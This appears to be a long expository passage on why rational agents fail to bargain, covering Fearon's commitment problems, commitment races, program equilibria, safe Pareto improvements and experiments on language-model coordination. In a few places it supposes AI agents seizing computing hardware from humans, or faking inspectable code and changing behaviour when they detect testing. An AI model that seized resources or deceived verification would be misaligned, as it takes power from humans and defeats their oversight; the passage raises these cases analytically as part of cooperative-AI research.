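Asking B how much it needs would not help A, because a weak B would also say 4. Fearon proves this for a more general model. If messages do not themselves change either side's payoffs and A does not choose its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and talking does not change the risk of war. He finds this pattern in July 1914, when the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats against Serbia. The warning had little effect in Berlin, where the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

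Governments can make their warnings more believable by mobilising troops, signing alliances or staking their reputations at home. Such a signal is informative only if a government less willing to fight would not want to copy it. Actions that create a real risk of war meet this condition because a resolute government fears war less, so a government may have to take that risk to show its resolve.

A side can also weaken itself by proving its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and a good plan for an offensive, but explaining the plan to the Russians would have spoiled it. The Russians would also have had no reason to believe mere claims about the quality of Japanese troops.

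Such disagreement can eliminate the bargaining range. If A and B are both sure of winning, each values a fight at 8, and no split of 10 units gives both of them that much. But when two rational agents discover that they disagree, each should wonder what the other knows. Fearon knew of no clear case in which a government lowered its estimate of its own chances because a rival stood firm. He took this to suggest that errors of judgement may explain such disagreements better than military secrets do.

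Private information is also a poor explanation for long wars. Powell notes in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* that a quarter of civil wars last at least ten years and a tenth last more than twenty-five. After a few years of fighting, each side usually knows what the other can do and how much it will endure. Powell calls the shift from studying information problems to studying commitment problems a research "bet", because some models do produce long conflicts from private information alone.

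### Promises from an agent that is growing stronger

A and B can end up fighting even if neither has private information. In another of Fearon's models, A proposes a division in every period, and B accepts it or fights. Suppose the prize is 10 units per period and a fight reduces each agent's payoff by 2, once. The winner takes all 10 units per period from then on. A would win with probability 0.3 if they fought now, but 0.7 in any later period. If δ is 0.7 and we add up discounted payoffs instead of averaging them, having all 10 units forever is worth 10/(1 − 0.7), or 33.3.

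If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 33.3 − 2 = 21.3. If it waits a period, fighting will be worth only 0.3 × 33.3 − 2 = 8, so from then on A will offer B 2.4 per period, just enough to match that. B therefore attacks, because even if A gives up all 10 units in the first period, B gets only 10 + 0.7 × 8 = 15.6 by not fighting.

A permanent 3.6–6.4 split would give B the same 21.3 as fighting, and would give A 12 instead of the 8 it can expect from a fight. A would promise this split now, but in the next period it could cut B's share from 6.4 to 2.4, and B would accept the cut because fighting would no longer get it more. B can foresee this, so A's promise is worthless to it, however well the two understand each other. B attacks because it expects a small share if peace continues, not because it fears that A will attack later.

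In Fearon's notation, where p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift and c_B is B's cost as a fraction of one period's prize, B attacks if

δp₂ − p₁ > c_B(1 − δ)².

A higher δ raises the left side and lowers the right, so patience makes the attack more likely. In the folk theorems, patience helps sustain cooperation because the victim of cheating can punish the cheat later. Here B can punish A only by fighting, and by the time A breaks its promise, B would rather not fight. If B could commit to fighting over any cut in its share, it would not need to attack now.

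Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), tested this prediction with university students. The experiment used the same costs and chances of winning as the example above, and rejecting an offer led to a costly lottery for the whole prize. Each period led to another with probability 0.7 for one group and 0.3 for the other. Each group had 36 students, who played in sessions of 12. Each student played all 11 others once, then all of them again. In theory, B should reject every first-period offer when the probability of continuing is 0.7. When it is 0.3, A should offer 73 per cent of the prize and B should accept. The table shows the percentage of first-period offers that students rejected.

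| First-period offers to B | First time through: 0.7 | First time through: 0.3 | Second time through: 0.7 | Second time through: 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All offers | 54 | 55 | 63 | 51 |
| At least half the prize | 48 | 38 | 61 | 45 |
| At least 70 per cent | 43 | 24 | 61 | 35 |

Once the students had some practice, a longer expected future led to more fighting. The clearest evidence is the gap between 61 and 35 per cent for generous offers. The gap between 63 and 51 per cent for all offers could more easily be chance (p = 0.08). Many students in the 0.3 group offered too little, averaging 63 per cent of the prize the second time through, which helps explain why their partners rejected so many offers. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the effect much better than the predicted rates.

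According to Powell, fighting is unavoidable, no matter who makes the offers, if the shift in power is larger than the bargaining surplus, the amount that peace would save. In the example, A's expected payoff from fighting rises from 8 now to 21.3 in the next period. That later payoff is worth 14.9 today, so the shift is 6.9, while peace would save only the 4 units that the two would spend on fighting. If A could borrow from someone else, it might pay B enough in advance to keep the peace. A could also give away part of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let rivals make matching gains in territory. Powell acknowledges that the condition requires a very large shift, and that an agent that is falling behind could offset some of it by spending more on arms.

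The same difficulty arises when getting more of the disputed thing makes a party stronger. In 1939 Finland refused to cede a few small islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad, partly because the Finns expected him to use them to extract more. Finland and the Soviet Union went to war. AI agents could face the same difficulty in dividing computing hardware, including hardware they had seized together from humans, because whoever got more of it could become more capable and demand still more.

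A large advantage from striking first can also make every deal unenforceable. Suppose again that A and B are dividing 10 units once and lose 2 units each if they fight, but that whoever attacks first wins with probability 0.8. Each agent then expects 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6 units from attacking first, so no split of 10 can give both enough to refrain. If the attacker wins with probability 0.6, each expects only 4, and any split that gives both at least 4 is safe. Repetition may not help, because the victim of a successful attack may not survive to retaliate. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often caused a war by itself, since European leaders in 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems harder to solve.

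### Two claims that nobody can take back

Now suppose that A and B know each other's strength fully and can make any commitment binding. Each locks in a claim of 3 or 7 without seeing the other's choice. An agent that has locked in 7 must fight if it gets less, and a fight leaves both with 0.

| A's payoff, then B's | B locks in 3 | B locks in 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 3** | 3, 3 | 3, 7 |
| **A locks in 7** | 7, 3 | 0, 0 |

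If A claims 3, it gets 3 for certain. If it claims 7, it gets 7q on average, where q is the probability that B claims 3, so claiming 7 is better if q is above 3/7, or about 43 per cent. If each agent thinks there is a one-half probability that the other will claim 3, both claim 7, expecting 3.5 on average, and both get 0. Neither can then end the loss by giving way, as either could in the previous section's standoff.

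Each agent has made the best choice given what it believed, but both beliefs were wrong. According to Clifton, Fearon's list omits this case because Fearon assumes that agents will play an efficient equilibrium if there is one. Clifton assumes only that each agent maximises its expected payoff by its own estimates, and the two agents' estimates may be inconsistent with each other. Powell is sceptical of wars that arise from failed coordination because nobody has explained why the two sides would coordinate on war. But A and B did not coordinate on anything, since each hoped for a peaceful outcome in which the other gave way.

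Even if rational agents predict each other correctly, they can still clash. They would not both claim 7 for certain, but in one equilibrium each claims 3 with probability 3/7 and 7 with probability 4/7. Both then claim 7 about a third of the time, and each agent averages 3. There are also two peaceful equilibria, 7–3 and 3–7, so the agents still face a bargaining problem.

If the agents can see each other's commitments, each wants to commit first. Once A locks in 7 and B sees this, B does best to claim 3. But an agent that hurries may have to commit before it can find out whether the other already has, and if both hurry, both may claim 7. *The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes this danger for "consequentialists", agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, even when someone's past malice created the options they now face. Such an agent will accept 3 from a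 bully, which gives others a reason to bully it. Kokotajlo warns that commitments made too early can be disastrous, though he labels his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held".

Gathering information can be a disadvantage in such a race. If B knows that A will look at B's commitment before choosing, B can safely lock in 7, but that claim is risky if B knows that A will choose without looking. A may therefore prefer not to look, and B may reason the same way. An agent could instead adopt a policy of never giving in to an early claim. This would make early claims against it less attractive, but the policy is also a commitment and can clash with another agent's commitment.

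### Would sufficiently rational agents ever fight?

Some people expect superintelligent agents to settle every dispute, since fighting would waste gains that both sides could have had. Clifton's classification of the causes of conflict lets readers check this expectation one cause at a time.

For private information, the optimistic case is fairly good if agents can prove what they say. The strongest agents would reveal their strength in order to get better terms. Others would then know that any agent that stayed silent was not among the strongest, so the next strongest would gain by revealing theirs, and so on down the line. This can fail if the proof would also expose a weakness, as Japan's war plan would have done. In that case an agent could disclose the information only on condition that the other bound itself not to exploit it. If agents can make such conditional disclosures and commitments,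 an efficient equilibrium always exists. Binding commitments would likewise deal with shifting power, because A could guarantee B its 6.4 per period. (The next section examines how software agents might do these things.)

Clifton suggests that early AGIs may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect one another or design trustworthy successors. An agent that stopped to make itself more transparent could also fall behind its rivals. Even very advanced agents might be so complex that others could learn how willing they are to fight only by running compute-intensive simulations of them.

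These abilities don't let A know whether B will claim 3 or 7. Even agents that are good at proving things and binding themselves sometimes have to commit before they know what others will commit to. The Center on Long-Term Risk warns that better commitment technology could make matters worse by letting several AIs lock in incompatible demands. Clifton adds that partial improvements in credibility may encourage agents to make more threats, some of which they will then have to carry out. The evidence for this is thin because it comes from the centre's internal modelling.

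*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post about artificial superintelligence, originally argued that an agent could escape the race by not simulating its rival until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposal might work in a more limited way, by preventing a small overlap between two commitments from leading to disaster. In the sharing game, A and B might then lose only a little, instead of everything, when their claims total 10.5. That would be an improvement, but they would still have reason to race.

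### When a fight costs an agent little

All of this assumes that both agents want to avoid the damage from a fight. A spiteful agent, meaning one that values harm to the other, may mind that damage less. In the one-off division of 10 units, a fight is worth 3 to each agent. If each agent's satisfaction is its own payoff minus s times the other's, A accepts any share above 3 when s = 0, but needs more than 4.33 when s = 0.5 and more than 5 when s = 1. If both agents have s = 1, no split satisfies both of them more than fighting would, and both are indifferent between fighting and a 5–5 split.

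Clifton considers it unlikely that AGIs would see no downside at all to conflict, but milder spite would still narrow the range of acceptable deals, making the other causes of conflict more dangerous. A taste for risk would have a similar effect. Unforgiving agents, which would rather punish forever than accept a settlement they dislike, raise a different problem. If two such agents favour different settlements, they will behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither chose to commit.

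AI systems might acquire such preferences by learning from people who were more aggressive than they would, on reflection, want to be. Training could also reward spite directly. If developers select systems for how far they outscore their opponents, lowering an opponent's score by a point helps a system as much as raising its own by a point, which corresponds to s = 1. Clifton proposes finding and removing such training environments, as long as this doesn't make the systems less competitive.

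## Commitments, code inspection and merged successors

Software agents may have ways to avoid conflict that people mostly lack. An agent might show another its source code, bind itself by handing control to a program it cannot change, or put its resources into a successor that both agents designed. Most of these methods make a deal enforceable but don't settle how A and B divide their 10 units. A few others accept that the agents disagree and limit the resulting losses.

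### Programs that read each other

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) studied games in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other programs' text before choosing a move. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, both players can submit "If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect." Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect. Tennenholtz calls such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

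A and B could both submit this program: "If the other program is identical to this one, contribute, and claim 7 on behalf of A or 3 on behalf of B. Otherwise seize." They then split 7–3 in a single encounter. If one agent submits anything else, the other's program seizes, and the agent that deviated gets at most 2. The same program works with any other split that gives both agents at least 2, so A's share can be anything from 2 to 8, compared with 2.8 to 7.2 in the repeated game at δ = 0.9. Tennenholtz proves in general that program equilibria can produce every feasible, individually rational payoff, so the folk theorem's result holds without repetition. If A submits the 7–3 program and B the 3–7 version, the texts differ and both seize.

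When programs compare each other's text, even two agents that want the same split will seize if one program contains an extra space. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that simulate their opponent instead. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposed one for the prisoner's dilemma. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until one of the simulations happens to cooperate outright, after about 1/ε steps. Each simulation above it then copies that cooperation, so both programs cooperate. This prevents failures caused by differences in wording, but the agents can still fail to agree on who gets 7.

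Programs are one way to make a conditional commitment, a binding promise to act in a certain way if the other agent has bound itself in a specified way. In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues proved a folk theorem for commitment devices in general. According to DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Sufficient Conditions for Cooperation Between Rational Agents*, such devices guarantee that an efficient equilibrium exists as long as nobody has private information. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) point out in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* that to agree on one efficient outcome, the agents may first have to agree on what would happen without a deal. If A and B each expect to end up with 7 by default, no contract dividing 10 units will look like an improvement to both.

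Being able to read each other's code can also give agents a reason to be stubborn. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants that must pick the same time slot for a meeting, though their users prefer different slots. Suppose each user expects the other's assistant to insist on its user's slot unless it reads a program that never gives way. Each user then does best by submitting such a program, so both do, and the meeting doesn't happen.

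### Secrets shared on condition

Conditional commitments don't help an agent that is afraid to reveal its strength, so in 2022 DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed a second device, conditional disclosure. It reveals an agent's private information only if the other agent's device would do the same and the other agent has also committed to cooperate. Together, the two devices give the guarantee of an efficient equilibrium mentioned earlier.

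In the earlier case where B might be weak and accept 2, or strong and fight for less than 4, A expected 6.2 and ran a 30 per cent risk of a fight. If A instead binds itself to offer 4 to a strong B and 2 to a weak B, and B's device reveals which it is, they never fight and A expects 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. B gets the same as before, so it can withhold disclosure until A promises it part of the extra 1.2. A fight would leave A with 2, so even with disclosure a weak B could hold out for anything from 2 to 8, and a strong B for anything from 4 to 8.

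DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest two ways to build such a device. Designers could keep an AI's goals in a separate module from the one that carries out its commitments, so that another agent could inspect the commitment module without seeing the goals. Or the agents could examine each other's code inside a secure simulator that lets no unauthorised information out.

### One successor for two agents

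A and B could also replace themselves with a single successor that maximises a weighted sum of their utilities. They would hand over everything they control to it and shut themselves down. Neither could then cheat the other or exploit a later shift in power between them, but they would first have to agree on the weights.

The resource from the section on bargaining rules shows how much depends on that choice. A's utility from a share s was 10√s and B's was 20(1 − s). If the successor puts weight w on A's utility and 1 − w on B's, it gives A more until the weighted value of a little extra is the same for both:

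5w/√s = 20(1 − w), so √s = w/(4(1 − w)).

Each of the four bargaining rules then corresponds to one weight.

| Rule that the successor reproduces | Weight on A's utility | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.50 | 6% |
| Nash | 0.70 | 33% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.71 | 38% |
| Egalitarian | 0.76 | 61% |

Equal weights sound fair but give A almost nothing. Raising A's weight from 0.70 to 0.76 nearly doubles its share, and at 0.80 A gets everything. The weights also depend on the arbitrary units in which each agent measures utility. Agents that disagreed about shares have no reason to agree about weights, and they have more reason to hold out when the deal is permanent, as in Fearon's standoff.

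A weighted sum works even worse when both agents value every unit equally, as in the sharing game, because the successor gives all 10 units to whichever agent has the larger weight. A and B could toss a coin for the larger weight, which would give them 5 units each on average. They could also write the 5–5 split directly into the successor's goal, but they would still have to agree on that split.

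The Center on Long-Term Risk describes how talks between two agents, A and B, over a merged successor could fail. A demands 50 per cent of the successor's values whatever happens. B demands 80 per cent and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses.

### Is the code on display the code that runs?

All of this assumes that A can check what B has bound itself to do, and nobody has shown how A could. B might display a harmless program and run a different one. It might hand over a true copy of itself while keeping a modified one on another machine, set to start later. If A tests the copy by simulating an encounter, the copy may work out that it is being tested and change its behavior. Reading the code may not help either if B is a neural network, because there is no obvious way to tell from its billions of numerical weights what it will do.

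A third party that both agents trust could host them and certify which programs are running. The agents would need to find such a host and be sure that neither had copies elsewhere. More capable agents may invent better ways to verify programs, but also better ways to deceive, and it is unclear which would be more effective. Most research on program games does not cover this problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues, for instance, assume that players read each other's source code exactly, and leave weaker assumptions to future work.

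Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, study promises that others can check afterwards from the agent's actions, without looking inside it, such as a promise never to use a certain weapon. If the agent breaks its promise, a court can punish it or it can lose its reputation. They think that any outside enforcement more or less requires this sort of promise. But punishment comes only after the breach, so an agent that expects to win everything by breaking its word once has little to fear from it, just as an impatient agent has little to fear from grim trigger.

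### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

Agents that can make binding commitments may still disagree about what is fair. For such cases, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2013 that an agent should accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the other side does not profit from making it.

In the sharing game, let A think that 5 each is fair, and let B demand x, more than 5. If A refuses, both get 2 from then on. If A accepts with probability p, B averages px + 2(1 − p). This stays below the 5 that B could have had by asking for an even split as long as

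p < 3/(x − 2).

| B's demand | A accepts with probability just under | B averages just under | A averages about | Total, about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.75 | 5 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| 7 | 0.6 | 5 | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 7 |

An agent that always gave way would invite demands for 8, while one that always refused splits it considered unfair would get only 2 from any partner whose idea of fairness differed even slightly from its own. Under Yudkowsky's rule, small differences cause small losses. If B sincerely believes that it deserves 6, the two agents reach a deal three times out of four and together average 8.5 of the 10 units, compared with 4 if they always refused each other.

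The rule also requires A to give up 4 and take 2 when the random draw results in refusing B's demand for 6. This deters B only if B believes A will do it and knows in advance what A considers fair. The rule doesn't limit what an agent may call fair, either. If A declared that it deserved 7, it would be following the rule correctly by accepting B's proposal of 5 each less than a third of the time. Two agents that both adopted self-serving standards would again waste most of the surplus.

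### The same demands, a less destructive clash

The approach in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) keeps the demands as they are but changes what happens when they clash. Such a safe Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off, however the original game would have been played.

Suppose A and B leave the bargaining to delegates. As in the earlier example of irrevocable commitments, each delegate locks in a claim of 3 or 7. If both lock in 7, they sabotage each other and both principals get 0. Suppose instead that A and B agree to forbid sabotage, so that in that case the delegates reach a standoff worth 2 to each principal. They also instruct the delegates to treat a standoff as if it were worth 0.

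| Claims locked in | Payoffs by default | Payoffs under the agreement | Payoffs that the delegates pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| 7 and 3 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 | 7, 3 |
| 3 and 7 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 | 3, 7 |
| 7 and 7 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

The delegates face the same numbers as before, so they should make the same claims. If they would have settled on 7–3, they still do, and if they would have clashed, each principal gets 2 instead of 0. A and B don't have to agree on which will happen, or even predict it.

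The odd instruction to the delegates is essential. In the equilibrium where the delegates randomise, the agreement raises each principal's average from 3 to about 3.65. But if the delegates knew that a clash was really worth 2 and acted on it, each would claim 7 with probability 4/5 instead of 4/7. These bolder demands would make them clash 64 per cent of the time, which would cancel the entire benefit of forbidding sabotage and return each principal's average to 3.

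In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, two countries both want an oil-rich desert and appoint commissions to decide what to demand. If both send armies, they fight a war worth −3 to each. The countries instead tell their commissions to raise no army, and to dislike an unarmed dispute as much as they would have disliked the war, although the dispute is worth 1 to each country. Each instruction has to be conditional on the other, because otherwise one country could disarm while the other still sent an army.

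Calling this safe requires assumptions about how the delegates play. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates never choose an action that is worse than another whatever the opponent does, and that removing such actions does not change how they play. They also assume that delegates play isomorphic games in the same way. Two games are isomorphic if one turns into the other when we rename the actions and rescale each player's payoffs. These assumptions are mild for a delegate that really pursues the payoffs it was given, but less so for one that knows its principal's true interests. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) later applied the idea beyond delegation, for example to a designer who must choose between sets of rules that each allow several equilibria.

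The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two other forms. In simulated conflict, agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they honour the result of a simulated war. In the even fight over 10 units, each agent lost 2 by fighting, so the fight was worth 3 to each. A simulated war with the same odds is worth 5 to each. The other form is a surrogate goal, which an agent gives its successor as a decoy. For example, A's successor might care about the destruction of some worthless object slightly more than about real damage of the same severity. B would then do better to threaten the object, and if B carried out the threat, A would lose nothing it originally cared about. This works only if the successor gives in to threats against the object as readily as it would have to threats of real damage.

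None of these arrangements settles who gets what. An agent that would have ended up with 3 still ends up with 3, so a strong agent can accept these arrangements without giving up any bargaining power.

### Would each agent opt in on its own?

Oesterheld and Conitzer let the principals choose an improvement together, and assume they have no definite beliefs about how the delegates will play. DiGiovanni and colleagues ask whether an agent with such beliefs, looking out only for itself, would opt in. Their agents submit what they call renegotiation programs, which work like this:

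1. Each program contains a default plan, such as "demand 7 and sabotage if refused", and some fallback outcomes that its owner would accept.
2. If the other program does not renegotiate, the program follows its default plan.
3. If both renegotiate, they work out what the two default plans would lead to. If that outcome is wasteful, they look for a fallback that is at least as good for both and that both accept.
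4. If they find none, they follow the default plans.

In the dispute over a successor's values, A would still demand 50 per cent and B 80 per cent. When the talks failed, both would fall back on trying to take over without the doomsday device.

Under certain assumptions, each agent expects to do at least as well with a renegotiation program as without one. But the agents may then insist on different fallbacks, which would recreate the original problem. DiGiovanni and colleagues address this partly by letting each program accept a set of fallbacks, which can depend on the other's program. They prove that agents then have no reason to avoid programs that guarantee each of them at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. Roughly, no agent does worse than if it had given in completely.

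If A and B can only split their units 7–3 or 3–7, or randomise between the two, the lowest efficient payoff is 3 for each. The guarantee then means that a clash that would have left each with 0 leaves each with at least 3. The guarantee is much weaker if they can divide the 10 units freely. One agent taking all 10 is then efficient, so the lowest efficient payoff is 0, and sabotage at 0 each already meets it. The guarantee still excludes outcomes worse than total surrender, like the doomsday device. DiGiovanni and colleagues also show that the guarantee cannot be raised in general, because agents with some beliefs have no reason to accept anything better.

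The floor is low because a generous fallback would reward stubbornness. If A offered 4 each after a clash, B would get more by clashing than the 3 it gets by giving in.

The proof assumes that the agents know each other's payoffs, read each other's code perfectly and submit their programs independently. It also assumes that when two programs give an agent the same expected payoff, the agent chooses the one that accepts more fallbacks. The agents must also be certain that others won't punish them for offering a fallback, for example by bargaining harder.

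That last assumption is now in doubt. If an agent is sure to get at least 3 from a clash, claiming 7 gets it either 7 or 3, while claiming 3 gets it only 3. It then has nothing to lose by claiming 7, and two agents that both see this will clash every time and may get only 3 each. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where the paper's authors worked, now says that the algorithm behind the guarantee needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally. The likely fix is to offer it only to agents that don't raise their demands in response, but the centre has not yet confirmed that this works formally.

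Even an exact version of that condition may not be enough. An agent might meet it by demanding 60 per cent whether or not its counterpart joins the scheme, but it might have demanded only 50 per cent if it had known from the start that the counterpart would stay out. The centre regards it as an open question whether agents also need to rule this out.

A surrogate goal arguably works only if the agent adopts it before making any other bargaining commitment, because an agent that sets its demands after adopting the goal has a real stake in the threats it will face. The centre worries that AI systems could make a crude commitment first and lose the option of adopting a surrogate goal. Developers could also remove that option by accident. For example, a rule that forbids an AI to change its values without human approval would block an AI that could no longer reach any humans from adopting a surrogate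 goal.

### Token games and outside bettors

Oesterheld and Conitzer's method requires A to see that B's delegate treats a standoff as worthless, which brings back the verification problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this problem with a token game. The players first promise to turn each possible pair of token moves into a particular real outcome, or into a lottery over several. They then write down their moves, which have no effect in themselves, and reveal them simultaneously. Anyone can check afterwards whether the players kept their promise, and the players can play the token game themselves instead of using delegates.

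In their 2026 paper, Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the players make payments too. In one example, a game of Chicken, each player dares or swerves, and they crash if both dare. The second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player would never concede voluntarily, but conceding produces the highest total, and with suitable payments it can make the other outcomes better.

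| Moves | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |

Every payoff v is now 0.5v + 2.5. This keeps the players' incentives in the same proportions, so they should play the token game as they would have played the original. The change can't leave either of them worse off.

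The method does not help A and B when their delegates choose between 3 and 7. The 7–3 and 3–7 outcomes already use all 10 units, so no token game can improve either outcome for one agent without hurting the other. The payoffs of 3 and 7 must therefore stay the same, and the only rescaling that does this also leaves the payoff from a clash at 0.

A and B could still gain by bringing in an outsider. In this scheme, they always produce the full 10 units, whatever they claim, but keep only what they would have received by default. The rest goes to whoever bought a security from them beforehand. It pays 10 if both claim 7, 4 if both claim 3, and nothing otherwise. If the buyer expects each agent to claim 7 with probability 4/7, the security is worth

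10 × 16/49 + 4 × 9/49 = 4.

If the buyer pays that price and A and B share it equally, each averages 5 instead of 3. They still clash just as often, but the clashes no longer destroy anything. The buyer is taking an ordinary gamble and so needs to estimate the probability of a clash, although A and B don't need to.

The scheme requires that the buyer cannot influence the play and that the agents do not see the price before they play, since it might change their beliefs about each other. The agents must also make no other commitments before the sale, or they could raise the price by committing to clash.

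To see how often these methods help, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player. Token games with payments produced safe improvements much more often than earlier methods did, and the improvements were larger. Real negotiations may have more structure than random payoff tables, so these results are only a rough guide. Payments also tended to make it harder to choose among the improvements, because they let players shift gains from one to the other. A and B would have to agree on how to share the price of their security, and B may see no reason to accept only half.

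## What language-model agents do when they must coordinate or divide

The agents in the previous section submit programs and work out equilibria. Most current AI agents instead run on language models, which read a description of a situation and write a choice. Only experiments can show whether such agents coordinate or clash. So far they have done fairly well at matching a partner's choice. There is less evidence on how they divide gains, and it is less encouraging.

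### Matching an unseen partner

Aharon and colleagues gave more than 20 models two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that other researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The questions have no correct answers. The options in one are Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. Players either pick an option, guess what a partner picked, or try to pick the same option as a partner who is also trying to match them. A match pays both players equally, so they have nothing to divide.

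Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times in each of three random orders. The score for a group of answers is the chance that two answers drawn at random agree, multiplied by the number of options. With five options, random choice scores about 1 and unanimity scores 5. The table gives average scores for people and two model families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, without extra guidance.

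| Questions | Instruction | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam | Guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 |
| Amsterdam | Coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham | Pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham | Guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 |
| Nottingham | Coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models' lead over people is largest when nobody has asked them to match anyone. On the Nottingham questions, people's score rises by 0.98 between "pick" and "coordinate", while Llama's rises by 0.29 and Qwen's by 0.15. This suggests that the models match mainly because they have similar habits, while people have different tastes but set them aside when they need to match.

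These scores compare each model only with others in its family. When the researchers pooled Llama, Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-oss models, people clearly did better than the models on the Nottingham questions under "guess" and "coordinate". The researchers also report that people beat single families on these questions, but the paper's own figures for Llama seem inconsistent with that. The answers to individual questions are more informative than the averages.

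When people had to match each other's choice of time, they overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models split between two of the times. Among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario, people favoured Florida and the models tended to take whichever option came first. Among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, people mostly chose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime.

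Hints in the prompt about what to look for changed the models' answers a great deal. When told that both players came from Nottingham, the models chose Saturday night almost every time and scored 4.74. When told to prefer the option least like the others, they chose Ontario, the only option outside the United States, and scored 2.86. People had scored 2.88 on that question by choosing Florida. People matched other people about as well as models matched other models, but a person paired with a model would nearly always have failed to match.

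Mixed groups generally did worse. For a sample of both people and GPT-oss-120B, the "coordinate" score was 0.87 lower than for people alone on the Nottingham questions and 0.54 lower on the Amsterdam ones. The hint about a shared home town reduced these gaps to 0.49 and 0.09. A and B could likewise each have a reliable focal point and still fail to coordinate if their developers had trained them on different material.

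### Why more reasoning did not help

GPT-oss models can reason at a low, medium or high setting before they answer. Aharon and colleagues expected higher settings to help, because earlier work had suggested that people coordinate better when they can think more about the task. They found no clear improvement, and scores sometimes fell.

The models' written reasoning helps explain this. At higher settings, GPT-oss-120B often gave a more elaborate argument and then chose the first option in the list, supposing that another language model would do the same. The experimenters had shuffled the list, so the first option varied between runs. Two agents could coordinate this way if they saw the list in the same order and knew that they did.

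Reasoning can also make a model overlook the obvious answer. With the hint about Nottingham and the high reasoning setting, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978 because the football club Nottingham Forest won the league that year, and chose red from a list of colours because it is the club's colour. Both answers are connected to the city, but longer reasoning produces more candidates without showing which one the partner has in mind.

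### Dividing discs with recorded people

In the Bargaining Table game, two players divide discs of different values scattered on a 9 × 9 board, where the players also have squares. Without communicating, each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If both assign a disc to the same player, that player gets its value. If they disagree, each loses 20 per cent of its value.

In one of the games, five discs are worth 12 in total. Any assignment of the discs that both players agree on is an equilibrium, since a player who deviates on any disc only incurs the penalty. There are 32 such equilibria, and a player's share ranges from 0 to 12. Players could choose among them by assigning each disc to whoever is nearer on the board, which happens to give each player 6.

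Aharon and colleagues paired GPT-oss with the recorded choices of 93 university students in ten such games. They compared it with simple programs, including a greedy one that claims everything, a cooperative one that assigns each disc to the nearer player, and an adaptive one that earlier researchers had trained on other students' choices to earn as much as possible. The table shows total payoffs over the ten games.

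| First player | First player's payoff | Recorded students' payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 23.8 | 27.6 | 51.5 |
| Language model | 29.1 | 31.7 | 60.8 |
| Cooperative program | 31.7 | 33.9 | 65.6 |
| Adaptive program | 36.1 | 16.0 | 52.1 |
| Greedy program | 37.5 | −11.1 | 26.4 |

Two greedy programs playing each other lose 20.8 each, which is 20 per cent of the total value of the discs on the boards, so that total must be 104. Pairs of students therefore obtained about half of the available value, while the language model and its student partners obtained 58 per cent. The model did better than people for both itself and its partner, mostly by avoiding disputes.

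But it did not earn the most for itself. The greedy program earned 37.5 because the students had already conceded many of the discs and could not react to its demands. The players face the same choice between stubborn and flexible play as the developers in the concert game.

GPT-oss-120B did not exploit the students even when instructed to maximise its own payoff. With that instruction it averaged 27.3, slightly less than the 28.5 it earned without it. It may have been avoiding a clash, or it may have missed the opportunity. A stronger model given the same instruction might find it.

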